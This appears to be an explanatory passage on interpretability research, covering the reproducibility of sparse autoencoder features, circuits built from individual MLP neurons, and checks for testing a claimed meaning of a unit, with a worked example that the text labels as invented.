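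The unstable features also occupied fewer dimensions than the stable ones, and they spanned a similar subspace from run to run. This suggests that the SAEs found the same region of the space but divided it up differently. To test whether crowding features into few dimensions could cause the instability, Gerasimov and colleagues built 32-dimensional artificial activations from 100 known features, 20 of which they confined to a single plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly in every run, but those in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Sparsity evidently could not determine a unique set of directions when 20 were crowded into two dimensions. The experiment shows that crowding is enough to cause instability, but real models may have other causes as well.

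Gerasimov and colleagues review proposals from 2025 for making dictionaries more stable, which tie dictionary directions to typical data points, impose an order on the features, or train on text written by the model itself. Their own method pools the features from several runs, removes near-duplicates, and initializes a new SAE with those that reappear most often. After brief further training, the new SAE had a much larger share of stable features than an ordinary one and explained nearly as much variance. But the further training made some of the features less stable, which suggests that less reproducible directions help with reconstruction.

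A feature can be useful even if it is not reproducible. Paulo and Belrose found that many unshared latents were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while its closest partner in the other SAE responded to something unrelated. They recommend treating a dictionary as a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activations. That standard is reasonable for someone who wants to detect a particular kind of text and can test the detector directly. It is not enough for the more ambitious hope, which they also describe, of listing every feature in a model to verify that it never lies, because a deception feature missing from one dictionary might appear in another trained from a different seed.

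A readable explanation is also weak evidence by itself. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, some features still received high scores from an automatic interpretation procedure, but they were far less stable than in the trained model.

### The return to MLP neurons

Some researchers have responded to these problems by going back to individual neurons in the MLP blocks, where the nonlinear function fixes the axes, unlike in the residual stream. Interpreting neurons also requires no extra training and leaves no reconstruction error.

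Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that earlier comparisons put neurons at a disadvantage by using the MLP's output, after a matrix has mixed the neurons' activations and projected them back into the residual stream. They instead used the activations before that matrix. They tested subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, such as choosing "are" after "The parents" and "is" after "The parent". For each kind of sentence, they looked for the smallest *circuit*, a set of units that produces the right preference when all other units in the comparison are held at their average values.

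Circuits made of neuron activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of MLP outputs. With a better method for estimating each neuron's influence, about 200 neurons reproduced the behaviour almost perfectly, and holding those neurons at their averages removed it. Circuits made of SAE features were about the same size as those made of neurons. Arora and colleagues hypothesize that the nonlinear function explains why neuron activations gave smaller circuits than MLP outputs.

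For questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", rescaling a single neuron in layer 23 could change the model's top answer from the capital to the state in most of 50 cases.

A neuron that responds to several seemingly unrelated things is called *polysemantic*, and polysemanticity has been the main argument against interpreting neurons. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) summarise a different view from Nick Cammarata's *Neural networks are already clean* (2026), that much apparent polysemanticity arises because neurons generalise repeatedly across related patterns.

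Shilov and colleagues searched Llama-3.1-8B for groups of neurons that work together on many different prompts. One group of six neurons makes the model choose a word that starts with a vowel after "an". They measured the effect of removing neurons by KL divergence, which is 0 if the model's predictions stay the same. Removing the six neurons gave a median of 4.99. They also tested keeping these six and removing the rest of the 86,016 neurons in the same six layers, except for four that rank among the most important on more than a fifth of all prompts. This gave a KL divergence of only 0.053.

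Groups of up to 128 neurons accounted for at least one layer's contribution on 10.3 percent of new prompts, compared with 3 percent for a random baseline. The search could miss groups, so the true share may be higher. But this result doesn't show that most of the model's behaviour depends on small groups of neurons, and explaining one layer's contribution is much less than explaining a prediction.

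Polysemantic neurons remain hard to interpret. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* reports that even the neurons most strongly associated with a concept consistently respond to other concepts too. Different concepts tend to activate a neuron in ranges that overlap little, so the neuron's activation value may be easier to interpret than whether it is active.

### Three checks on a claimed meaning

Suppose someone looks at the sentences that most activate unit 512 of a layer, sees that they all contain "not", and concludes that the unit detects negation. We can test the claim on 2,000 pairs of sentences, such as "The shop is open" and "The shop is not open". (The results below are invented.)

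**Randomly rotated axes provide a baseline for the unit.** Unit 512 has the highest correlation with negation of all the units on half of the pairs, and its correlation is 0.45 on the other half. We then rotate the layer at random, pick the best new axis on the first half and score it on the second, and repeat this for 100 rotations. We pick the best axis each time because unit 512 was also chosen from among many. If the rotated axes score between 0.30 and 0.38, unit 512 lines up with negation better than chance would explain. If they score between 0.40 and 0.50, the layer represents negation, but unit 512 is not unusually aligned with it.

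De Varda and colleagues use the same procedure for properties of language, keeping both sentences of a pair in the same half so that the test sentences are new. The procedure is less useful for a direction found by a standard linear probe, because a probe retrained on the rotated layer finds the same direction, expressed in the new axes. For such a direction, a probe trained on shuffled labels is a better comparison.

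**We can look for a counterpart of unit 512 in a network trained from another seed.** The order of units is arbitrary, so the counterpart can have any index. We find the unit that correlates best with unit 512 on the first half of the sentences, say unit 1,730, and check whether it also responds to negation on the second half. As a control, we should repeat the search after rotating the second network's activations, because similar geometry alone can produce a good match. In a residual stream, a counterpart may appear only after we align the two networks with a rotation, in which case they share a direction but not a coordinate.

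If we find no counterpart to unit 512 in another network, the unit may still detect negation in this one, but we shouldn't expect the finding to carry over to other networks. Large models often have no second training run to compare. Training a second SAE on the same network takes much less compute than retraining the model, but it only tests whether the SAE's features are reproducible.

**We can change a unit and observe the output.** For example, we can set unit 512 to its average value while the model reads "The shop is not open, so we" and check whether the model becomes more likely to continue as if the shop were open. Setting the unit to zero is simpler, but as Arora and colleagues note, this can create activations that the network doesn't normally produce. We should also change other units by the same amount and test sentences unrelated to negation. If changing unit 512 disrupts every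 kind of sentence, the effect is real but provides little evidence about negation.

If removing unit 512 changes nothing, other units may serve the same function. Shilov and colleagues found this among the six neurons for "an". With the other neurons in those layers removed, removing any one of the six left the KL divergence between 0.06 and 0.07, almost the same as with all six present. Removing the two most important ones raised it to 0.65, and removing a third as well raised it to 2.20. By contrast, in a group that copies names from earlier in the text, removing a single neuron raised it from 0.05 to 7.37. Before rejecting the claim about unit 512, we should therefore remove it together with other units that respond to negation.
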